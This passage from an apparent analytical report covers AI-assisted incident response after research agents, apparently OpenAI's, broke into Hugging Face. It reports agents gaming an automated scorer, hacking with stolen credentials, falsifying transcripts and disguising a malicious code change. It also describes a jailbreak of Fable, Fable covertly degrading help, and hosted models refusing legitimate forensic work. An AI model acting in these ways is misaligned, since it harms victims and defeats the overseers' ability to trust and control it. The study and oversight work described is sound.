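| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Not stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Not stated |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
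| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Two weeks, with delays |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None set |

A forensic team needs only Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access to prove their identity and describe their security work. It also asks them to confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Companies also supply their legal name, address and registration number, while individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID. OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities and planned work, and requires individuals to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key.

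The two programmes differ in which models they unlock. All of Anthropic's tiers include recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so an approved defender gets Anthropic's most capable line with fewer blocks. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. During an incident, a Blue customer therefore has to choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and one that is less likely to refuse.

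Approval doesn't remove every safeguard in either programme. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI says a system-level block can still appear if a request looks high-risk or too ambiguous, and that customers who think a block is mistaken should contact support. Contacting support is slow for a team with an intruder on its network. Neither company's programme guide gives a refusal rate for approved users.

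### Applying before the attack and during it

Speed is the main reason to apply early. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, down from seven business days in October 2026. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved about three hours after Claude blocked their work. The newsletter speculates that early approvals went to people with a public record of security work. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that OpenAI's programme kept rejecting an application even though the identity check had succeeded, while Anthropic's had approved the same person at once. These individual cases don't show how long a typical applicant waits.

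Even two days is long compared with the July attack, in which the agents spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face reports that its own models finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A team that waited two days for permission would lose most of the time saved.

After approval, an administrator still has to turn on access for the right project or group of users, and at OpenAI the change can take up to 15 minutes to work. Companies that use Anthropic's models through another firm's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. A company that has just been broken into may also struggle to meet the entry conditions, because it would have to vouch for its control of passwords and keys when it has most reason to doubt that control.

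Victims often bring in outside forensic specialists, as Hugging Face did, and the programmes have separate rules for this work. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's incident needs further approval, which takes about a week. OpenAI permits work on other people's systems with explicit authorisation, but doesn't let customers pass their Daybreak access on to clients. It is therefore worth asking an outside firm in advance which models it may use, and for which clients.

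Some defenders will not get access at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A forensic company that works mostly for the police could fall into that group. ORF Middle East, the regional arm of an Indian think tank, makes the broader criticism that only a few hundred vetted organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who the next victim will be. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has opened Defense Access to individuals and to organisations on ordinary paid plans. But defenders still have to apply, and a small manufacturer with no security staff is unlikely to think of it before an attack.

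### How much of the problem vetted access solves

Both programmes existed when Hugging Face was attacked. OpenAI was taking applications in June 2026, and Anthropic's programme was also open, though Anthropic says that in July the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet. If Hugging Face had joined Anthropic's programme, its staff could have expected fewer blocks from Opus, but Fable would still have refused. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention either programme. The refusals suggest that the safeguards on the accounts it used either hadn't been relaxed or hadn't been relaxed enough.

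In its disclosure, Hugging Face described the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. This position is sensible because the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face also hinder some attackers, and a provider that can recognise defenders can help them while keeping those safeguards in place for others.

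Vetted access probably solves most of the refusal problem for a defender who has already been approved, switched it on and tried it out. Incident response and malware analysis are named purposes of both Daybreak Blue and Defense Access, and an identity check provides information that a filter can't get from the text. Some permitted work is still blocked, though less often. Even a low rate of blocks matters in a large investigation, as the example of 352 requests showed, so a team still needs somewhere to send the requests that fail. Vetted access solves much less for a defender who applies only after the break-in, and the provider can later narrow or withdraw it.

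Antipov describes several of Bianco's proposals for handling requests that are still refused, including a hybrid arrangement in which software automatically passes them to a backup model that the organisation controls. The backup can be a self-hosted open-weight model or the organisation's own model on rented cloud machines, and companies in the same industry could share the cost of one. If vetted access has already cut the refusals to a handful, a slower or weaker backup may be good enough because it has only a few batches to process. The backup also needs testing because it may refuse some requests itself.

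As a first practical step, Bianco suggests that security teams measure how often their models refuse. The most useful test would replay the logs of a past attack, including payloads, through the same account and software that the team would use in an emergency. If a team sends 352 such requests and none is refused, it can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below about 0.85%, provided that the requests are independent and resemble those of the next attack. At that rate, the team could still get about three refusals in a new investigation of the same size. Providers also change their models and safeguards often, so a result may no longer hold a few months later.

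## Conflicts of interest when the provider's agent is the intruder

A hosted model's safety filters can block forensic work no matter who is behind an attack. A conflict of interest arises only when the company that supplies the model also has something to lose from the investigation. After the July intrusion, OpenAI's interests could conflict with those of the victim, Hugging Face, for four reasons: OpenAI had made the intruding agents, held the records of their actions and reasoning, was a possible defendant, and sold models that Hugging Face could use to study the attack.

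A company can mislead a victim on purpose only if it knows that its own agent was the intruder. OpenAI says it found this out on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day, which would mean it knew for at most a few hours before Hugging Face did. It would be much more dangerous if a lab found out and kept quiet while the victim continued sending it logs.

### What the maker and record-keeper could hide

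The maker of an intruding agent benefits if the incident looks small, unavoidable or well handled. It can delay telling the victim or word its account in its own favor. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But KQED points out that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's team had noticed the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. The wording flattered OpenAI, although OpenAI credited Hugging Face in the same announcement with stopping the intrusion and starting the forensic work.

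More seriously, a maker might describe one incident in detail and leave out another. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May 2026 incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and it is unclear whether the company knew of it in July.

Whoever keeps the records can delete them, withhold them or hand over a favourable selection. Records can also disappear by accident. The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) describes how OpenAI's engineers erased material that lawyers for the *New York Times* and other newspapers suing the company had gathered in more than 150 hours of searching its training data.

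OpenAI seems to have taken more care in July. According to its technical report, it preserved the compromised package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, and later preserved the files its agents had left with another company. It also encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it means nobody outside the company can run the model to see how it behaves.

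### The provider as a possible defendant

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), carries both criminal and civil liability (Alston & Bird, 2026). OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and broke into production systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a person who did the same would probably have violated the CFAA. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Act for what an autonomous agent does, both in this case and in Anthropic's test incidents.

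A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the CFAA requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI anyway, and compares the case to the Morris worm, which a student released in 1988 and which spread far beyond what he had planned. The comparison is weaker than it seems because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

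Courts have given little guidance. On 5 August a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a CFAA claim over Perplexity's AI agents, which had covertly accessed private Amazon customer accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, and OpenAI's were not. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya observes that the relevant Act dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly.

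A civil negligence claim wouldn't require intent. It would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack and whether they responded reasonably, so the warnings of May and June could matter more in court than anything the agents did at Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to be careful about what it publishes about those warnings, even if it has nothing to hide.

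This also affects how to read the work of CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in. In its July updates, OpenAI said CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. OpenAI later described CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often arrange breach investigations this way, and in the US their lawyers can then argue that the experts' work is privileged, meaning an opponent in a lawsuit has no right to see it. A victim therefore can't count on getting CrowdStrike's full findings. An expert who validates findings for a client also has a narrower job than one who decides independently what to investigate.

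### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could request further data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

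The transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning arrived in stages.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The reviewers found the low figure in the second row by picking messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, confirmed the gap and supplied a much fuller set. In the final data, the reviewers could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. This is a good way to test whether a lab has handed over a convenient selection. However, OpenAI also made the copy of the board that the messages came from, so the check would not reveal anything missing from that copy.

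The reviewers found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so most of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into fooling it into thinking they had earned their answers honestly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

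OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The events of May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's systems were also outside its scope. OpenAI had reasons for the dates, since its agents first gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June and made their last serious attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. But a negligence claim would depend on most of the excluded subjects. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the reviewers did a good job but left open what OpenAI knew and when.

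OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. It limited the reviewers to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose a conflict of their own, which is that they want labs to keep inviting outside investigators. They write that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation.

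OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the messages that agents had left one another in the months before the attack, which its staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face, by contrast, had published code and evidence from its systems. The outside review quotes many messages, but they come from the week of the attack. The reviewers say the prompt required each agent to use only one specified flaw, but nobody else can rerun the test from that description.

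Shortly before the review began, METR had called for broader investigations than this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The reviewers in this case could not run the research model or analyse its training data.

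### What the law requires labs to report

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the July intrusion arguably didn't qualify. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve actual harm on a scale that the intrusion did not reach, such as injury or death. The remaining one requires all of the following:

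- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour
- it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois define the term in the same way.

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The outside review, published sixteen days later, included evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. This strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive, although they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it does little to settle whether the risk was catastrophic. The order of events also exposes a flaw in the law that Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July. A developer may need a full investigation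 to learn whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to bring such facts to light.

Even a report that the law did require would have done little for Hugging Face. It would have gone to a state office and could have contained little more than a date and a short summary. The law exempts such reports from public records requests, as the text on CounselStack shows. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are normally due every three months, so they would not help a victim with an intruder on its network.

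OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits of safety practices. Such audits would at least give someone other than the lab a standing right to examine what it does.

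In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how these duties apply to a research model that a company never put on the market, though OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena add that the Act lets the Commission share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could receive some information this way. It would still go to regulators first, and the victim would depend on them to pass it on.

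### The provider as seller of the investigating model

If a company's agent attacks a victim who then investigates with that company's model, the company could hinder the investigation by leaving strict safeguards on the victim's account, serving a weaker model or adding hidden instructions. This would weaken the case against the company. The company might also gain a customer, since a frightened victim is likely to buy security tools. In the announcement that admitted responsibility, OpenAI said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face had already begun its forensic work using open-weight models. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's published account of the intrusion.

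There is no published evidence that OpenAI or any other provider steered or deliberately hindered a victim's investigation. The known refusals of Hugging Face's requests came from models made by Anthropic, which had no part in the intrusion. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because Hugging Face did its early analysis without OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had little opportunity to interfere, and a slight slant in a model's answers would be hard to detect.

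The outside review shows how much control a provider has over an investigation that relies on its model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers initially interfered with the work. OpenAI switched the classifiers off for them, which they call crucial to their work. It also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million by the third visit. OpenAI could have stalled the review by leaving these restrictions in place.

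A seller also has an interest in how people explain the attack. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged what its agents did. This claim reassures customers and directs attention to the test settings rather than the models. It is probably largely right. Wijk and colleagues didn't test it, because it was outside their remit, but they thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

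### Whether a model is lenient towards its own family

A provider that does nothing wrong might still supply a biased investigator if its models judge one another too leniently. This could happen even when nobody knows whose agent the intruder is.

Researchers have mostly studied the question by having models rate text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now obsolete, as judges of news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. Models trained to recognise their own writing better also favoured it more, in a roughly linear relationship.

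Later work separated bias from merit more carefully. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the ratings of nine models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each overrated its own answers and those of other models from the same company. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. It found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but that some bias remained when a model's own answer was wrong.

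These results may not carry over to a break-in. A model rating a summary judges style and quality, and it can recognise its own style. A victim's log consists largely of commands, addresses and times, which contain much less of that style. Reading a timestamp to establish when an agent stole a password also leaves little room for leniency, though deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone leaves a lot.

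The closest evidence on attack records comes from the outside review, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had a second copy of the model check the case, it suggested that the first write-up may have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

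The review doesn't show that the model accepted the agent's excuses because the same company made both, since the reviewers don't report running the same transcripts through another company's model. Any model that reads millions of words of an agent's reasoning may start to accept its excuses, whoever made the agent. If that is the cause, switching to a rival's model wouldn't help much. A fair test would give several companies' models the same transcripts, with the names of the intruding models removed, and compare their verdicts with those of human investigators.

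The problem is probably smaller for a victim than it was for the reviewers. Hugging Face had the agents' commands but not their private reasoning, so its models read fewer of the agents' excuses. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, though they noticed no instance of it. They believe that different prompts would partly fix the problems they saw. A simple precaution is to ask the model, before it discusses motives, to list each act that the victim had not authorised.

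### Rival models, open weights and the missing records

If a victim knows whose agent broke in, it can use a rival company's hosted model. This removes the intruder's maker from the analysis, but the rival has an interest in making that maker look careless. That interest is hard to act on. The rival would have to train its model in advance to be harsh on competitors, or interfere with a customer's work during an emergency, and getting caught would badly damage its business. Anthropic would have had another reason for restraint in July, since within days it was disclosing break-ins by its own models.

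A victim that doesn't know whose agent is behind the attack can't confidently choose a rival company's model to investigate it, because the company it picks may be the source. It can instead give the same evidence to models from two unrelated developers and have a person examine where they disagree. This catches bias in one developer's model, but not errors that both models share.

A self-hosted open-weight model reduces the conflict of interest further, because the intruder's maker can't alter the model, limit its use or choose its safeguards during the investigation. The model's own developer may still have its own interests. Hugging Face used a model from China, as James reports, and its developer competes with OpenAI. But a developer has to build any slant into the weights before it knows about the incident, and people who have the weights can test for it. Self-hosting therefore almost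 completely solves the narrow problem of a provider that might interfere with the analysis.

An open-weight model can't supply the records that only the lab holds. Hugging Face's logs showed thousands of actions but not the reasoning behind them. Only the lab's transcripts showed that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and no model could have inferred that from Hugging Face's data with any confidence. To get such records, a victim needs the lab's cooperation, a court order or an investigator with legal powers. A victim would be wise to ask the lab in writing, as early as possible, to preserve everything. The victim's analysis on its own machines is still valuable, because it can be compared with the lab's version.

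Hugging Face also has an interest here, because it distributes open models and gains if defenders decide they need one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's own announcement to call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Experts in the Independent Tribune's article say a company that suffers a break-in may face lawsuits. That risk is a reason to present the attack as exceptional and the harm to customers as slight. OpenAI also benefits if the attack seems exceptional, since an unprecedented attack is easier to forgive than a preventable one. These interests don't make Hugging Face's evidence false. Its statement that hosted models refused its requests is a specific claim that Anthropic could dispute, and Andrew Ng's team had similar trouble. Its general advice to keep an open-weight model ready needs more independent support.

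Hugging Face also changed its account of the intrusion after publication. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit replaced strong language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. The original wording probably went too far, since the outside review found that the agents were not mainly looking for answers. A suspicious reader might still wonder whether OpenAI, which had contributed to the account, had asked for softer wording. Dubach doesn't treat the changes as a failure of public reporting, but argues that corrections should carry dates so that readers can see what changed and why.

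## How a defender can lose access to a hosted model

Even a provider with no stake in an investigation can stop serving the customer running it. Losing access stops every request to a model, sometimes within minutes, rather than holding up a single request as a refusal does. A defender can lose access in five main ways.

| How access ends | Usual trigger | Notice | How the customer can contest it | Time to recovery |
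|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suspension | Activity that resembles misuse, or a fault in the provider's checks | Often none | Appeal to the provider | No fixed deadline |
| Provider's decision under its terms | A suspected breach, a security threat or a commercial dispute | From none to 30 days | Talks, then arbitration | Days to never |
| Government order | A national security concern | None in the known case | The provider negotiates for everyone | About 19 days in the known case |
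| Withdrawal after an incident | The model has attacked someone or proved unsafe | Probably little or none | No practical route | Unknown for a model on sale |
| Outage | A technical fault or too much demand | None | Nothing to contest | Usually hours |

### What the contracts allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken its rules, that its services are under attack, or that the law forbids it to serve that customer. It can also do so if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts to provide written notice" of a suspension but sets no minimum notice period. It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the law requires it.

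OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas's automated summary lists three grounds for suspension: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or of OpenAI's policies, and a need to prevent harm. The May 2025 version of the agreement had much the same grounds. It required OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer, but allowed suspension "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary". It also gave OpenAI no general right to end a contract early for convenience, whereas Anthropic can drop a customer after 30 days without giving a reason. That difference could matter to a victim that is thinking of suing its provider.

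OpenAI's usage policies let users appeal a suspension, according to ConductAtlas. Formal dispute procedures are too slow for an emergency. Anthropic's terms set aside 45 days for informal talks before arbitration, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement set aside 60. The agents at Hugging Face did most of their damage in three days. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order, but few courts would grant one within hours.

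OpenAI and Anthropic also cap compensation for most claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both exclude lost profits, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the effects of a suspension. A manufacturer that spends $20,000 a year on an OpenAI model could recover at most $20,000 under this cap, even if a stalled investigation cost it more.

### Suspensions and commercial cut-offs

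Forensic work may make automated suspension of a defender's account more likely. Providers look for misuse across many requests as well as in single ones, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists such retrospective analysis among the model's safeguards. A team that sends hundreds of batches of attack code, some of which a classifier blocks, could easily look like a persistent attacker. Vetted access should reduce that risk. No provider has published figures on how often it suspends defenders by mistake.

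A break-in can also lead directly to a suspension. An intruder who steals a company's API keys can use them to run its own attacks, and the provider will see the misuse under the company's name. Anthropic holds customers responsible for all activity on their accounts and requires them to report a compromise promptly. A company that reports one will probably have to replace its keys and may lose service for a while, just when it most wants the model.

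Some suspensions are mistakes. PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* reproduces a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that a fault had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended" and said it was restoring access.

The best-known cut-offs of business customers arose from competition between AI companies. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its direct capacity for Claude 3.x models. Windsurf then asked its users to supply their own Anthropic keys. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying that OpenAI's use broke its restrictions on competitors. In January 2026 Anthropic acted against outside tools that ran heavy automated work on Claude subscriptions, and steered that work towards its own coding product or pay-as-you-go prices.

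The first two cases are a poor guide to a hospital's risk, because a hospital doesn't compete with Anthropic. A security company that sells its own AI tools has more reason to worry. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing models, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar rule. It's debatable whether a private forensic model competes with Claude, so a defender who plans to train an open-weight backup on Claude's answers should ask a lawyer first.

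### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic initially had Fable give worse help, without telling the user, on requests suspected of serving the development of rival frontier models. Towards AI reports that researchers objected and that Anthropic apologised on 11 June and switched to visible blocks and fallbacks.

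At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Export controls usually restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but this order barred every foreign national from using the two models, even inside the United States. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. *Fortune* reported the shutdown within hours (Kahn, 2026).

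The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests of other models on the same tasks, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If those results are right, the order removed a hosted model because of an ability that was also available in a model anyone could download. The government took a more serious view, and Towards AI cites a report in *WIRED* that the National Security Agency judged some of Fable's guardrails removable. Anthropic tested only the technique in Amazon's report, so its results don't show how much more a determined attacker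 could have got out of Fable.

More than 80 security executives and technical leaders signed an open letter on 14 June asking the Commerce Department to lift the restrictions. Talks the next day ended without a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users, made up of over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abroad or to foreigners in the US, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, but customers of the big cloud companies had to wait longer.

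Fable also came back with stricter safeguards. To settle the dispute, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and it admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Hugging Face submitted its attack logs to Fable about two weeks later. The new classifier may have caused some of the refusals its staff received, though the logs would probably have triggered the old safeguards too.

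For most customers the loss was partial, because they could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model the same evening. Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 probably lost the most, since its main attraction was doing work that Fable blocked. American organisations outside the first group, and all foreign ones, still didn't have it when Anthropic announced the end of the controls. The order also applied to people rather than places, so even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American victim would have had to keep foreign members of its response team, and any automated system working for them, away from the models.

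Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. One case is little evidence of how often this will happen again. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, which should make surprises rarer. But it has also asked for a durable legal process to give defenders certainty about access, which suggests it doesn't think they have that certainty yet.

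Governments can also put pressure on customers through procurement. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Such a label might force a defence contractor to give up a model that everyone else can still use.

### When a lab withdraws a model that has attacked someone

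A lab that learns its agent has broken into another company has good reason to stop the model quickly. If the victim is using the same model to investigate, shutting it down protects other potential targets but also leaves the victim without it. This risk arises only in attacks by a lab's own agents, and it is greatest with a responsible lab, which would act fastest.

OpenAI reports that the shutdowns it made in July 2026 did not affect the availability of its products. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it blocked the ExploitGym test from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the attack and had locked away their weights. It later found one more version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main research model and of models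 derived from it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, remained available to customers.

Customers kept their models largely because the model that did most of the damage had never been on sale. If GPT-5.6 Sol had led the attack, OpenAI might have paused it, or might have argued that the commercial version's safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It could also have kept the model running and tightened the classifiers for hacking, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. That would have left most customers unaffected but hindered forensic teams immediately. A government might also have intervened. The June order was based on a demonstration with what Anthropic called minor vulnerabilities, and a break-in at another company would have given officials a stronger argument.

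The timing makes this risk smaller for urgent work, because a lab can't withdraw a model in response to an attack until it knows about the attack. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face had announced that the flaws were closed and the compromised machines rebuilt. A shutdown on 20 July would have come too late to hinder most of the containment, but it could still have disrupted the longer reconstruction of events, which Hugging Face didn't publish until 27 July. If a lab notices an attack first, the shutdown might come before the victim has checked its logs.

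No provider is publicly known to have cut off a victim during an incident. Hugging Face had requests refused but kept its access, and OpenAI brought it into its trusted access programme once the connection was clear. A small company that lost its account during a break-in might never say so, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Still, a provider would have little to gain from abandoning a customer in an emergency, so a cutoff seems more likely to be accidental than malicious.

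### A second provider

The cheapest protection against losing access is a working account with another provider. It helps in the case of a mistaken suspension, a commercial dispute, most outages or the withdrawal of one company's model. It would have been enough in June, when the order named only two models.

A second account helps less when one event affects several providers. Suppose two hosted models are each unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons (all the rates here are invented). One model alone would be down for about 88 hours a year, but both would be down together only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. If a shared cause, such as an order covering every American model above some level of hacking ability, also stopped both for 0.1% of the time, the time with neither model available would rise to nearly ten hours a year, about nine of them from the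 shared cause. Adding a third American provider would remove most of the 53 minutes but wouldn't reduce the nine hours, because the shared cause would stop that provider's model too.

The switch to another model also has to work during an attack. Towards AI recommends keeping prompts and tool definitions outside any single provider's system, measuring how much performance drops on the fallback model, and practising the switch every quarter with a named person in charge. Greenberg Traurig warns that customer commitments and rules on data handling may require a review before a company sends its work to a different model. It's better to finish that review, and any application for vetted access at the second provider, before an attack. The firm also advises companies to record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

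### A better contract or a cloud reseller

A large customer can negotiate limits on suspension. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement in April 2026. Under that version, OpenAI can no longer suspend the service for a breach of its policies, any suspension may last only as long as the problem reasonably requires, and OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute. But OpenAI may still suspend even the federal government's service without warning where reasonably necessary, and it must obey a legal order whatever it has promised a customer. Most victims have far less bargaining power, so a contract is at best a partial remedy for them.

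Buying through a cloud company creates a separate account, which may survive a dispute with the model's maker. How much protection this gives depends on the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers two routes to Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). Amazon Bedrock keeps the customer's data within Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic itself operates the other, Claude Platform on AWS, so it probably gives little protection against a decision by Anthropic. Neither route protects against the loss of the model itself. In June, customers of the cloud companies lost Fable along with everyone else, and they were behind Anthropic's direct customers in the queue to get it back.

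### Downloaded weights

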